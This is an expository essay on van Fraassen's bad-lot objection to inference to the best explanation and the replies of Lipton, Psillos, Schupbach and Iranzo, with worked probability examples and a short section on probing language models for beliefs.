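# Unconceived alternatives and the bad-lot objection to choosing the best available hypothesis

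## Choosing the best of the hypotheses on hand

Inference to the best explanation means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than the available rivals would. People reason this way at home, in court and in laboratories, and philosophers have argued for sixty years about when it is justified. *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, by the philosopher of science Finnur Dellsén, discusses an example from the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg. Someone comes home to find the front door open, the lock broken, furniture overturned, the contents of the shelves on the floor and the valuables gone. She concludes that a burglar broke in, took the valuables and made the mess in a hurry.

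A woman who comes home to a forced lock, a wrecked living room and missing valuables infers a burglary because a break-in would explain all three. Her evidence does not prove there was one, and she has no figures on how often a wrecked living room means burglary. A landlord could have forced the door to reach a gas leak, but that would not explain the missing valuables. A housemate with debts could have staged the scene for the insurers, but that would require an elaborate plot.

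Her reasoning has three steps. In *generation* she comes up with hypotheses that would, if true, explain what she sees. The hypotheses she formulates and compares make up her *lot*. In *ranking* she orders the lot from best explanation to worst. In *acceptance* she concludes that the best hypothesis in the lot is true. A person can do well at one step and badly at another. If she never thinks of what really happened, she will end up believing something false however carefully she ranks. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's famous objection is that the top-ranked hypothesis may be only the best of a *bad lot*, one that does not contain the true hypothesis.

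Scientific cases work the same way. By the early twentieth century there was a good deal of evidence that smokers got lung cancer more often than non-smokers. The lot, as Dellsén (2024) presents it in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, included the hypotheses that smoking causes lung cancer, that the correlation is a coincidence, and that lung cancer causes smoking. The statistician R. A. Fisher seriously proposed the last of these in 1959, suggesting that the disease might produce an unconscious irritation that leads people to smoke.

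### From Peirce to Harman and Lipton

The older name for this kind of reasoning is abduction, a term from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In Peirce's schema, someone observes a surprising fact, notices that it would be a matter of course if A were true, and concludes that there is reason to suspect A. On the usual reading, Peirce was describing how people arrive at hypotheses, and Dellsén shows why the schema could hardly justify believing them. A burning object goes out in a vacuum. Lavoisier's theory, on which burning combines a substance with oxygen, would lead us to expect this. The older theory, on which a burning object releases a substance called phlogiston into the surrounding air, would too, since a vacuum has no air to receive the phlogiston. The schema therefore gives reason to suspect both theories, even though they contradict each other.

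On Gilbert Harman's account in "The Inference to the Best Explanation" (1965), one infers that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any other hypothesis would. Harman named a few marks of a better explanation (it is simpler, more plausible and less ad hoc, and it explains more) but declined to discuss them further. He also did not address where the competing hypotheses come from, a question that most philosophers of science at the time did not consider part of their field. He wrote of "any other hypothesis", but a reasoner can compare only the hypotheses she has. The definition that Dellsén treats as standard therefore makes a small but important change by limiting the comparison to *available* competitors.

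Peter Lipton's book *Inference to the Best Explanation*, first published in 1991, brought the generation of hypotheses back into the discussion. Lipton described a generation stage, in which people produce a limited set of competing explanations, and an inference stage, in which they infer the best of these. The inference stage therefore includes both ranking the explanations and accepting the best one. The distinction matters because van Fraassen's objection applies only to acceptance.

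Philosophers also disagree about what "best" means. Katrina Elliott, in *Inference to the Best Explanation and the New Size Elitism*, finds two readings on a single page of Harman. The best hypothesis may be the one that would give the deepest understanding if it were true, or the one with the most theoretical virtues, such as simplicity and breadth. She argues that these readings can rank hypotheses differently. One creationist writer explains why distant stars are visible in a universe under ten thousand years old by supposing that light has been slowing down since the creation. Elliott holds that this hypothesis, if true, would explain the starlight just as well as the standard account does, but it lacks prior plausibility. She favors the second reading, but her dispute with the first is about how to rank the hypotheses in a lot. On either reading, a further argument is needed to conclude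 that the best hypothesis is true.

### Comparative and absolute judgement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) sets out the textbook form of the rule before criticising it: given evidence E and candidate explanations H₁, …, Hₙ, infer the truth of whichever candidate best explains E. The rule moves from a comparative premise, that one hypothesis explains E better than the others on a list, to the absolute conclusion that this hypothesis is true.

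A hypothesis can beat every listed rival and still be improbable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the householder gives the break-in a probability of 0.30, the landlord's visit 0.10 and the staged scene 0.05, and that at most one of these happened. The break-in is three times as likely as its nearest rival. It is also more likely false than true, because the remaining 0.55 belongs to possibilities she has not thought of. If L stands for "the truth is in the lot" and H is any hypothesis in the lot, then

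P(H) = P(H | L) × P(L).

Here P(L) is 0.45, and P(H | L) is 0.30 divided by 0.45, or about 0.67. She can get the 0.67 by comparing the listed hypotheses with one another, but she needs an estimate of P(L) to get 0.30 or any other absolute probability. Few people would assign as much as 0.55 to unlisted hypotheses after an ordinary burglary, but it is much less obvious how much to assign them when the question is what matter is made of.

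A theory can be far better than every available rival and still be worse than one that nobody has written down. Dellsén imagines a geological theory that gives an earthquake in a certain city next week a 0.1 per cent chance, while every other available theory gives it less than 0.00001 per cent. If the earthquake happens, the new theory will have given it more than ten thousand times the probability that any rival did, even though it too made the earthquake very unlikely. Scoring a theory without comparing it to others is not straightforward either. Dellsén doubts that there is a universal measure of simplicity or of the other virtues.

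In two episodes from astronomy, much the same reasoning led scientists to accept a true hypothesis and a false one. When the orbit of Uranus departed from Newtonian predictions, John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier each proposed an unseen eighth planet as the best explanation, and observers found Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, and astronomers again postulated a planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun, but no such planet exists. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts, a satisfactory explanation had to wait for Einstein's general theory of relativity, which nobody had conceived during the search for Vulcan.

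### Ruling out the rivals

The householder could also reason by elimination, as a detective might. She learns that the landlord was abroad all week and that the housemate spent the day in hospital, and she concludes that it was a break-in. This is *eliminative inference*, in which one accepts a hypothesis because one has ruled out its rivals. Its form is "H₁ or H₂ or H₃; not H₂; not H₃; therefore H₁". She does not have to judge which story is simpler, and if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. In inference to the best explanation, the losing hypotheses remain possible but rank lower. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, an article with the same title as his book, notes that a result that strictly contradicts a hypothesis entails that it is false, but that scientists can only occasionally judge evidence on such deductive grounds.

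Elimination works only if the premise "H₁ or H₂ or H₃" is true, meaning that the list includes the true hypothesis. The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem made this point about light. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, the wave theory implied the reverse, and Foucault's experiment found that light travels faster in air. Duhem did not think this refuted the idea of light particles, since the failed prediction also rested on other assumptions. But even if it had, that would not have established the wave theory. He wrote that two contradictory theorems in geometry leave no third option, whereas light might be neither particles nor waves in a medium: "is it forbidden to be anything else at all?"

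Harman's wording mixes the two kinds of inference. He required the reasoner to be able to reject all the alternative hypotheses, but then wrote only of one explanation being better than the others. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, a chapter on how scientists interpret controlled experiments, raises the possibility that in typical cases nobody can eliminate all the rivals, so people infer the best explanation without the warrant Harman wanted.

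It is often hard to tell whether a real argument works by elimination or by abduction. J. J. Thomson concluded that cathode rays consist of negatively charged particles, because the rays carry negative charge and bend under electric and magnetic forces just as such particles would. He wrote that he could "see no escape" from the conclusion, which sounds like elimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the argument as abduction because this was presumably the only plausible explanation Thomson could think of, but if so, he had no plausible rivals to rank or eliminate.

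### Scientific realism and its opponents

Nobody can see Thomson's particles, and philosophers of science disagree about whether to believe in such things. *Scientific realism* is the view that successful mature theories are at least approximately true, including in their claims about unobservable things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* counts something as observable if the unaided senses can detect it, which includes planets and platypuses but excludes proteins and protons. Mature theories are those from well-established fields, or those that have survived serious testing. Realists say "approximately" because even the best theories are probably wrong somewhere.

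Realists rely on explanatory inference, and they point out that everyone else does too. In *Scientific Realism*, Lyons quotes an example from van Fraassen, an opponent of realism, who hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet at midnight, finds that his cheese has disappeared, and infers that there is a mouse. Realists hold that scientists reason the same way when they infer photons from the photoelectric effect. Van Fraassen can accept the mouse without accepting the inference to photons, because people can see mice. His position, constructive empiricism, is that science aims at theories whose claims about observable things are all true, and that one can make full use of a theory without believing the rest of it.

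### When the evidence so far does not decide

Evidence *underdetermines* a choice when it is not enough to settle what to believe. For example, a shopper spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, buying at least one of each. She may have bought one orange and eight apples, two and six, three and four, or four and two. The total doesn't settle which, but looking in her bag would. The philosopher Larry Sklar calls this kind of underdetermination *transient* because it holds relative to the evidence people have at a given time. Underdetermination can also be permanent. Newton's mechanics yields the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant velocity, so no observation could decide between the two.

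Anyone can write out all four combinations in the shopping case, but in science the list of hypotheses is open-ended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes John Stuart Mill's warning that, besides two conflicting hypotheses that account for the known phenomena, there are "probably a thousand more which are equally possible" and which human minds are unfitted to conceive. An *unconceived alternative* is a hypothesis that nobody has formulated, though the evidence supports it about as well as the accepted one. Kyle Stanford uses the historical record of such alternatives to argue against believing fundamental theories, and his argument requires only transient underdetermination.

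### Language models and what can be read from them

Researchers have tested how well language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, reason towards explanations. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than sixty papers and, drawing on Lipton, divides the task into hypothesis generation and hypothesis selection. Some researchers supply the candidate explanations and ask the model only to choose, while others ask it to produce an explanation from scratch. A good score on the first kind of test therefore doesn't show how many explanations the model would have produced unaided.

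Other research studies the model itself. As a model processes text, it internally computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *feature* is a property of the input that can be read from these numbers, such as whether the text is in French or whether a sentence is a question. To read a feature, researchers train a small classifier called a *probe*. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Training a probe usually requires labels. For example, researchers run the model on sentences already marked as French or not French, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until most of the sums fall on the right side of the threshold.

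Labels are harder to get when the feature of interest is what the model believes, because nobody has a list of its beliefs to train on. *Label-free methods* sort statements into true and false without being given correct answers. Their designers seldom use Harman and Lipton's vocabulary, so reading the methods as inference to the best explanation is an interpretation, but the three steps are easy to identify in some of them. The probe's design determines which features it can read, and these form the lot. A score then ranks them. In one approach, the score rewards consistency, for instance by penalising a feature that marks both a statement and its denial as true. Finally, the researcher accepts the top-scoring feature as the model's belief.

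## Van Fraassen's objection that the best may come from a bad lot

In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), van Fraassen argues that there are no laws of nature. Defenders of laws, including the philosopher David Armstrong, had used inference to the best explanation to argue that there probably are laws, because laws would best explain the regularities people observe. Armstrong defended such inferences by saying that making them is part of what it is to be rational.

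Van Fraassen therefore objects only to the idea of a rule that goes beyond what the evidence logically implies, depends on the evidence alone, and must be followed by every rational person. In his view, someone who comes to believe a hypothesis because it explains things well is not irrational. She becomes irrational if she makes this a rule, and more so if she thinks reason compels everyone else to follow it.

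### The missing premise

The argument itself takes up about a page. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. People can compare only the hypotheses that someone has formulated.
2. The comparison shows, at most, that one of these hypotheses, H, is better than the others.
3. To believe H is at least to consider it more likely true than false.
4. H belongs to the lot, so it cannot be more likely true than false unless the truth is more likely than not to be in the lot.
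5. The comparison gives no reason to think that the truth is more likely than not to be in the lot.
6. Therefore the comparison alone does not justify believing H.

Believing H requires the further premise that the truth is more likely than not to be in the lot. Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, compares believing H without this premise to predicting an Olympic victory for a runner called Jones just because nobody else in Britain runs the mile as fast. Timing the British runners more carefully would not show how Jones compares with runners from other countries.

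The arithmetic uses the formula from the burglary example, P(H) = P(H | L) × P(L), where L says that the truth is in the lot. Suppose a scientist is 90 per cent sure that H is the true hypothesis if any in her lot is, and gives the lot a 50 per cent chance of containing the truth. Then

P(H) = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

That is too low for belief. Ranking the hypotheses better would not change this, because even if she raised the 0.9 to 1, H's probability would only reach 0.5. So van Fraassen can say that his objection holds whatever method people use to judge explanations.

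The missing premise is necessary for belief but not always sufficient. If H has a probability of 0.9 given L, P(L) has to exceed about 0.56 before H is more likely true than false. If H has a probability of 0.6 given L, P(L) has to exceed 0.83, and at 0.5 or less, no value of P(L) is high enough. Van Fraassen illustrates the last case with a horse race. He thinks it likely that one of the first six horses will win, and that No. 1 is the best of the six. If, say, he thinks there is a 0.9 chance that one of the six will win, and a 0.3 chance that it will be No. 1 if one of them does, then No. 1 has a 0.27 chance of winning. When he turns away and hears a great cheer at the finish, his best explanation is that No. 1 has just won, but he still does not believe it.

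Lipton calls this the argument from underconsideration and distinguishes it from two other sceptical arguments. David Hume argued that no evidence justifies any conclusion that goes beyond it. The bad-lot argument is much less sceptical, since scientists may rank their theories perfectly and still not know how likely the top one is. Arguments from underdetermination hold that the evidence supports rival theories equally well. That might still be true if scientists could write down every possible theory, but the bad-lot objection would no longer apply.

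### Privilege

Van Fraassen considers three ways of defending the inference that the best hypothesis is true. One is to claim *privilege*, meaning that our ways of producing hypotheses tend to put the truth in the lot. He attributes this view to the realist Richard Boyd and, more hesitantly, to Michael Friedman.

Van Fraassen rejects an evolutionary argument for privilege, that human minds must fit the world well enough to come up with the right ideas about it because humans have survived. He replies that natural selection favours only what has already helped creatures to survive. The moths of industrial England became dark because the light ones were more vulnerable, not because moths began to have more dark offspring. In the same way, our ancestors' survival does not make a new theory more likely to be true, because the theory's success or failure lies in the future.

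The philosopher Alvin Plantinga offered a theological argument instead. If God made people in his image, it is reasonable to think that he gave them the ability to guess the truth. Van Fraassen answers that God might have enabled people to tell love from lust without enabling them to guess correctly about quarks. He adds, though not as an argument, that an empiricist, who holds that experience is our only source of information, cannot treat an inborn liking for certain explanations as evidence that they are true.

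Neither reply rules out a more modest kind of privilege. Scientists use the theories they already accept to decide which new hypotheses are worth formulating, and this may well improve their chances of formulating a true one. Several later defenders of inference to the best explanation start from this point, although the accepted theories were themselves once the best of some earlier lot.

### Having to choose

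A defender could also say that scientists must choose among the theories they have. Van Fraassen agrees that circumstances can force people to act on the best available option, but he denies that they can force people to believe it is a good one.

He borrows an example from William James. A walker in the mountains has to jump over a crevasse or spend the night in the open, and either will almost certainly kill her. If she thinks she has, say, a 5 per cent chance of clearing the crevasse and a 2 per cent chance of surviving the night, she should jump, but her jump does not show that she expects to reach the other side.

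In another example, a princess must open one of ten doors, and there are tigers behind all but one. If she opens the third, we can infer that she thought it had at least a one in ten chance of being safe. If there may be tigers behind all ten, we cannot infer that. Scientists are closer to this second situation, since every theory they have may be false.

Scientists do stake their careers on theories, and van Fraassen asks what they would have to believe for this to be sensible. A physicist who thought that a life spent on a false theory was wasted would have to conclude that Newton wasted his life. But if she thinks it is worthwhile to find out where a theory breaks down, or to discover something that every later theory must account for, she can work on the best available theory for decades without believing it.

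### Retreating to a weaker rule

The remaining defence is that the rule was never meant to be so strong. The fact that a theory explains well might make it more likely to be true.

Van Fraassen replies that he believes many theories, perhaps never formulated, fit all the evidence so far and explain it at least as well as our best one. They disagree in many ways about what lies beyond the evidence, so most of them must be false. Since we know nothing else about our own theory that bears on whether it is true, he argues, we should treat it as a random member of this class and consider it very improbable. If there were twenty such theories, each incompatible with the others, a random one would have at most a one in twenty chance of being true.

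Van Fraassen accepts that one could object to how he counts rival theories. Two rivals might reject the same claim in our theory and differ from each other only on a question our theory doesn't address, and counting both would inflate the number of false rivals. So he allows only one rival for each way of disagreeing with each claim that goes beyond the evidence. He says there is still only one true way to agree or disagree at any point, and that most theories in the class are still false.

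Armstrong wrote that van Fraassen must be "having a bit of fun here". Van Fraassen more or less admitted it. He said he thought he knew what was wrong with the argument, but that his diagnosis belonged to a theory of knowledge in which rules like inference to the best explanation have no standing. People who accept the rule would have to answer the argument another way.

The argument's weak point is the claim about randomness. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), including van Fraassen himself, concede in *A Defence of Van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* that he "overplays his hand" there and gives no argument for it. They fall back on the claim that the mere possibility of equally good rivals makes the step to belief unwarranted. They give a real example from physics, Bohm's mechanics, which makes the same predictions as elementary quantum mechanics, but grant that physics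 may be unusual in this respect. The revised claim is easier to defend, but it no longer implies that our best theory is improbable.

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart tried to connect one explanatory virtue, simplicity, directly with truth. He argued that if the universe is simple, a simple theory that fits the phenomena is more probable than its denial. Van Fraassen replies that "simple" could mean two things here. It could mean that the universe has a certain kind of structure, and there can be evidence for that. Or it could mean that people find the universe easy to describe, but their past successes are poor evidence for that because they succeeded only with the parts they could describe. Similarly, a frog that notices small moving objects but hardly anything that keeps still may catch plenty of insects, but its success doesn't show how many motionless animals are around it.

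He adds that a simple whole can have complicated parts. "The living descendants of Geoffrey of Monmouth" is a short description of a group of people, but picking out the same people by address and blood type would require a very long one. So even in a simple universe, the simplest account of the part under study is not necessarily the most likely.

A more technical retreat is to give explanation a role in how people revise their probabilities. Van Fraassen argues against this with a story about a man named Peter and a die from an alien planet. Peter starts with ten hypotheses he considers equally likely, which put the die's chance of landing on a side called "ace" at 10 per cent, 20 per cent, and so on up to 100 per cent. After four aces in a row, the probability of a fifth is about 0.87 according to Bayes's theorem, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. But a preacher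 has persuaded Peter to give extra probability to hypotheses that explain the results well, so he would put it at 0.9.

Before the first toss, a friend sells Peter three bets at prices that Peter considers fair:

| Bet | Pays | If | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $10,000 | the first four tosses are aces and the fifth is not | $325.05 |
| II | $1,300 | the first four tosses are not all aces | $970.67 |
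| III | $300 | the first four tosses are all aces | $76.00 |

Peter pays $1,371.72 in total. If the first four tosses are not all aces, he collects $1,300 from bet II. If they are, he collects $300 from bet III, and the friend offers to buy back bet I. Peter now gives a non-ace on the fifth toss a 10 per cent chance, so he sells the bet for $1,000. Either way he gets back $1,300 and loses $71.72. If he had followed Bayes's theorem, he would have asked about $1,283 for bet I, and the friend would have had no guaranteed profit.

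Van Fraassen concludes that anyone who adopts a rule of giving bonuses for explanation is *incoherent*, meaning that by their own probabilities they will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. Lipton thinks this argument is flawed, and other philosophers have disputed it too. It is separate from the bad-lot objection, because Peter loses his money even though he assumes that one of his ten hypotheses is true.

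### Weak and strong readings

Philosophers disagree about how much the bad-lot objection claims. On a weak reading, we have no reason to think the truth is in the lot. On a strong reading, the truth is probably outside it.

On the weak reading, P(L) is unknown. If it could be anything from 0 to 1, a hypothesis with probability 0.9 given that the truth is in the lot could have any overall probability from 0 to 0.9, so it is sensible to suspend judgement. On the strong reading, P(L) is below 0.5. Every hypothesis in the lot is then probably false, including the best one, so we should disbelieve the best one.

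Ladyman and colleagues defend the weak reading, noting that van Fraassen wrote that our choice "may well be" the best of a bad lot, not that it probably is. On this reading, he needs only the premise that nobody has given a good reason to think the truth is in the lot. Anyone who wants to believe the best hypothesis has to provide that reason. Lyons (2025), in *Scientific Realism*, agrees and rejects the realist Stathis Psillos's view that the strong reading is the only reasonable one. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, would write such a requirement into the rule itself.

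Shaffer (2021), in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, attributes the strong reading to van Fraassen. In his reconstruction, the first premise is that the truth is always more likely to be among the hypotheses nobody has formulated. The second is that, if so, it is irrational to accept the conclusion of any actual inference to the best explanation. According to Shaffer, the first premise has purely logical support: infinitely many possible hypotheses, or at least a very large number, would explain any body of data, and people only ever consider a few.

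But a large number of hypotheses need not have a large total probability. Suppose there are infinitely many unformulated hypotheses, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on, each half the one before. They add up to only 0.1, which leaves 0.9 for the lot. The strong reading therefore needs a further premise about how probable the unformulated hypotheses are, not just how many there are. Shaffer rejects the argument for a different reason, arguing that it confuses what is rational for someone who knows every possible theory with what is rational for someone who knows only the formulated ones.

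Van Fraassen's chapter gives some support to both readings. He states the bad-lot objection in the weak form. A few pages later, his argument about random members of a mostly false class reaches a strong conclusion, but it depends on the claim about randomness that he and his co-authors later gave up. The weak reading is therefore the better one to test.

On the weak reading, the objection is often easy to meet in daily life. Van Fraassen gives the example of seeing dirty dishes and concluding that someone has eaten, but he denies that he infers this because it is the best explanation. He already considered it highly probable, given dirty dishes, that someone had been eating. A lifetime of meals gives him reason to think he has not overlooked the truth, whereas nobody has comparable experience of the possible theories of matter.

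### Ranking and acting on the best hypothesis

Scientists can accept the objection and still rank hypotheses. Van Fraassen calls the comparison a weighing of the evidence, and he thinks it is common sense that someone who already believes the truth is among certain options, and wants to choose one, will choose the best. It is less clear what he thinks the ranking measures. Lipton takes him to grant that scientists can reliably rank theories by how likely they are to be true. Lyons doubts that he grants this much, since scientists could reject theories that conflict with the data and choose among the rest for their simplicity, without supposing that simplicity is a sign of truth.

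Van Fraassen allows people to believe their best explanations, since he holds that it is rational to believe anything that reason does not compel one to disbelieve. Ladyman and colleagues therefore stress that he is attacking a rule of inference, not the practice of believing explanations. They and Dellsén note that the objection applies to both observable and unobservable things. For example, van Fraassen may believe that there is a mouse behind the wall, but he denies that any rule of explanatory inference obliges him to.

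People can also act on the best hypothesis without believing it, as the walker does when she jumps. But the ranking is enough to guide them only when they must choose one of the listed options. A doctor whose patient must have one of two equally safe drugs can give the one more likely to work. If she could also give neither, and the better drug has serious side effects, she needs to know how likely it is to work, which she can't learn just by comparing it with the other drug. Lipton observes that scientists face a similar problem when they decide whether to develop the best theory they have or look for a better one.

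## Replies to van Fraassen and revised rules of inference

Dellsén sorts the replies to van Fraassen into two groups. *Reactionary* replies hold that the bad-lot objection is mistaken and leave the rule of inference alone, while *revisionary* replies change the rule so that the objection no longer applies. He thinks the reactionary replies fail. He also points out that the objection affects philosophy itself, because philosophers often argue for a philosophical theory by claiming that it explains better than its available competitors.

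Every reply must address the missing premise that the truth is more likely than not to be among the available hypotheses. A reply may give a reason to believe this premise or show that the inference doesn't need it. It may also merely move the premise to another part of the argument, where it needs as much support as before.

### Comparing a theory with its negation

Lipton pointed out that scientists can always compare a theory with its negation. One of the two must be true, so this lot is never bad. If the theory ranks above its negation, it is more likely true than false, and scientists can conclude this without thinking of specific rivals.

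Dellsén answers that a bare negation usually explains nothing. The negation of the break-in hypothesis is that nobody broke in, took the valuables and made the mess. That does not explain the broken lock or the missing valuables, so the break-in is the better explanation. But any other hypothesis that would explain the scene is also a better explanation than its own negation. This includes the hypothesis that the scene was staged, which cannot be true if the break-in happened.

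If she instead compared the probabilities of the hypothesis and its negation, she would first need the estimate that van Fraassen says she lacks, because part of the negation's probability belongs to possibilities she has not thought of.

Lipton expected a reply of this kind and proposed arguing indirectly, from rankings of specific hypotheses. He relied on the principle that if X ranks above Y, and X implies that Y is false, then the negation of Y also ranks above Y. The principle is plausible because the negation of Y is at least as probable as anything that implies it.

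Suppose a detective's best hypothesis is that the cook committed a murder, and she then finds stronger evidence against the gardener. By Lipton's principle, "it was not the cook" now ranks above "it was the cook". Dellsén replies that the detective has an absolute verdict only on the cook, whom she has just dropped. She has not compared the gardener's guilt with his innocence, so he may still be the best of a bad lot.

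To reach a favourable verdict on a leading hypothesis, Lipton needs a more specific hypothesis that implies it. If "a burglar broke in at three o'clock" ranks above "there was no break-in", then "there was a break-in" must also rank above "there was no break-in". But the more specific hypothesis only adds a time to the original. Dellsén argues that if the householder could not compare the break-in with its negation as explanations, adding the time does not help her.

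### What good ranking requires

Lipton also argued that the objection is inconsistent, because anyone who grants that scientists rank theories well must grant that they come up with good ones. As Dellsén reconstructs it, the argument runs:

1. Scientists rank theories reliably.
2. They could not do this unless their background theories were largely or approximately true.
3. If their background theories are largely or approximately true, scientists generally come up with approximately true theories, since the background theories were themselves once candidates that scientists came up with and ranked.
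4. So scientists generally come up with approximately true theories.

The second step is there because scientists use theories they already accept to describe their data, decide what is relevant and build their instruments. If those theories were badly wrong, they would distort the ranking. A sound argument of this form would come close to supplying the missing premise.

Dellsén objects that "reliably" ranking theories can mean reliably putting the one with more evidence in its favour first or reliably putting the one closer to the truth first. Early in the twentieth century, geologists compared Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift with the accepted view that the continents stay roughly where they are. The evidence arguably favoured fixed continents, partly because it indicated that continents could not move as fast as Wegener's theory sometimes required. It came to favour drift only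 in the 1950s or 1960s, with the help of new technology for studying the oceans. So the earlier geologists ranked the two theories correctly by the evidence even though they put the one further from the truth first.

Lipton's argument requires the same kind of ranking in both of its first two steps. Scientists may well be good at ranking theories by the evidence, but they could be even if their background theories were badly false. Ranking theories by closeness to the truth probably does require good background theories, but scientists cannot do it when their evidence is misleading. Van Fraassen granted only that they weigh the evidence. Dellsén adds that van Fraassen can also reject the third step, since van Fraassen doubts that scientists arrived at their background theories by inference to the best explanation.

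Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, also objects that good rankings are fairly easy to get by luck. Scientists seldom compare more than three serious hypotheses, and someone choosing at random would put the one closest to the truth first half the time with two hypotheses and a third of the time with three. Lipton could reply that a long run of successes would be hard to attribute to luck, since someone tossing a coin would rank at least 16 out of 20 pairs correctly only about 0.6 per cent of the time. Iranzo answers that even such a run would support only a vague confidence in science as a whole, and we still couldn't tell which of its top-ranked theories to believe. It is also hard to see how anyone could count the successes without already knowing which theories are closer to the truth.

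### Background knowledge

Stathis Psillos uses background theories to defend the lot more directly. Countless hypotheses may fit the data, but scientists consider only those that also fit their background theories. If those theories are true, this leaves a small lot of good candidates. For example, when Augustin Fresnel tried to explain how polarised rays of light interfere, the hypotheses he compared all assumed that light is a wave and differed only on how the waves vibrate.

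This reply works best where accepted theories determine what the candidates are. Quinn (2022), in *Phylogenetic Inference to the Best Explanation and the Bad Lot Argument*, gives such a reply for biological systematics, the study of how species are related. Systematists assume that species descend from common ancestors, and this assumption generates the candidate explanations. If lineages always split in two and never merge, there are exactly three possible family trees for three species and fifteen for four. A biologist can then be sure that the true tree is on her list before she looks at any data. She still has to decide which features of the organisms to compare, which Quinn describes as a related challenge.

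However, her list is only as trustworthy as the assumptions behind it, and Iranzo makes this point against Psillos. Scientists chose today's background theories from earlier lots, using still older background theories, and van Fraassen can ask whether each of those lots contained the truth. Psillos replies that the evidence for some theories is so overwhelming that they are unlikely to be false. Iranzo answers that if evidence alone could establish a theory, Psillos would not need background knowledge to explain why scientists' choices are sound.

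Scientists also sometimes accept hypotheses that conflict with their background theories. Einstein proposed that light comes in discrete quanta when physicists thought it was a wave. If they had considered only hypotheses compatible with the wave theory, they would have excluded his.

Psillos complained that van Fraassen was asking realists to show that they could not possibly be wrong. Ladyman and colleagues answered that he asks only for a reason to think the truth is among the hypotheses being considered. Realists have arguments for believing their background theories, but the best-known ones rely on inference to the best explanation, which is the rule in dispute.

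Psillos also argued that van Fraassen has the same problem. A constructive empiricist who accepts a theory believes that it is *empirically adequate*, meaning that everything it implies about observable things, past, present and future, is true. But the lot might not contain an empirically adequate theory either. Ladyman and colleagues reply that the constructive empiricist would need a much weaker kind of privilege. If ten incompatible theories imply the same things about everything observable, and those things are true, then all ten are empirically adequate, but at most one is true. The background theories would also need only to be empirically adequate.

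In any case, they say, van Fraassen does not claim that evidence warrants belief even in a theory's empirical adequacy, and he accepts the scepticism that comes with rejecting inference to the best explanation. This protects him from the charge of inconsistency, but it will not satisfy readers who think evidence does warrant some predictions, because those readers still need to explain why the lots of hypotheses behind those predictions are good enough.

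Park (2023), in *The Supremacy of IBE over Bayesian Conditionalization*, makes a similar charge about van Fraassen's theory of explanation, which holds that an explanation answers a why-question and that context determines which facts are relevant to the answer. Park argues that van Fraassen supported this theory by inference to the best explanation, since he claimed that it solves puzzles that its rivals do not, such as why the height of a building normally explains the length of its shadow but not the other way round. If the bad-lot objection is sound, nobody is obliged to accept the theory. Van Fraassen could agree, though, because he allows people to believe explanations that reason does not compel them to believe.

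### Whether to blame the rule or the lot

Schupbach (2013), in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*, argues that van Fraassen blames inference to the best explanation for faults in the hypotheses people apply it to. In his example, Bill comes home late at night, knocks things over and slurs every word. He may be drunk, have suddenly developed a cognitive disorder, or be pretending to be drunk. The best of these explanations is that he is drunk, so we infer that he is.

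Schupbach distinguishes the form of inference to the best explanation from its content. The form is always the same, while the list of hypotheses is part of the content and changes from case to case. Logicians make the same distinction for *modus ponens*, the rule that lets one infer B from "if A, then B" and "A". People sometimes apply it to false premises and reach false conclusions, but nobody thinks this is a defect in the rule. Schupbach argues that to judge a rule fairly, we should assume that its inputs are good, which here means that the list includes the true hypothesis.

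Dellsén replies with a version of van Fraassen's mouse example in which the person never thinks of a mouse. She considers only that someone is playing an elaborate prank on her, that she is both hallucinating and losing her memory, or that the cheese has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, so she infers it. Her premises are true, since she did hear the noises and the prank is the best explanation on her list, but her conclusion is very improbable. *Modus ponens* never leads from true premises to an improbable conclusion, so Schupbach's comparison fails.

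Schupbach might insist on judging the rule only in cases where some listed hypothesis is true. Dellsén answers that obviously bad reasoning would also meet this standard. Suppose an adviser has offered ten hypotheses and nine have turned out to be false. If we assume that one of the ten is true, it must be the tenth, so believing the tenth just because the other nine were false would count as good reasoning.

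Schupbach judges the rule by P(H | L), the probability of the best hypothesis given that the truth is in the lot. But someone deciding whether to believe H needs P(H). Schupbach comes close to conceding this in a footnote. He doubts that anyone would infer the best explanation without already being convinced that the truth was among the options, and he suggests that this premise may have been implicit all along. Van Fraassen could accept this and ask what supports the premise. Schupbach also allows that the objection may succeed against particular inferences, such as those that scientific realists make.

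### Whether justification depends on comparison

Iranzo rejects the replies of Lipton and Psillos, but he also rejects van Fraassen's argument, because he thinks it assumes that people justify explanations by comparing them. In Iranzo's view, justification depends mostly on how good an explanation is in its own right. Scientists often have only one explanation for a body of data, and they can still be justified in believing it if, for example, it connects apparently unrelated facts and makes successful predictions. An explanation can also beat several rivals and still be too poor to believe.

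Iranzo also denies that van Fraassen has shown that better explanations probably exist outside the lot. Logic guarantees that other theories imply the same data, but one can construct such a theory by adding irrelevant claims to the current one, and the result explains nothing better. Aliens with superior minds might find a better explanation than ours, but that possibility does not make a better explanation likely. Past scientists' mistakes show that people are fallible, but Iranzo considers this point too general to undermine a particular well-supported explanation.

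These arguments answer the strong reading of the objection, on which the truth is probably outside the lot. To answer the weak reading, Iranzo still needs to give a reason to think that a good explanation is probably true.

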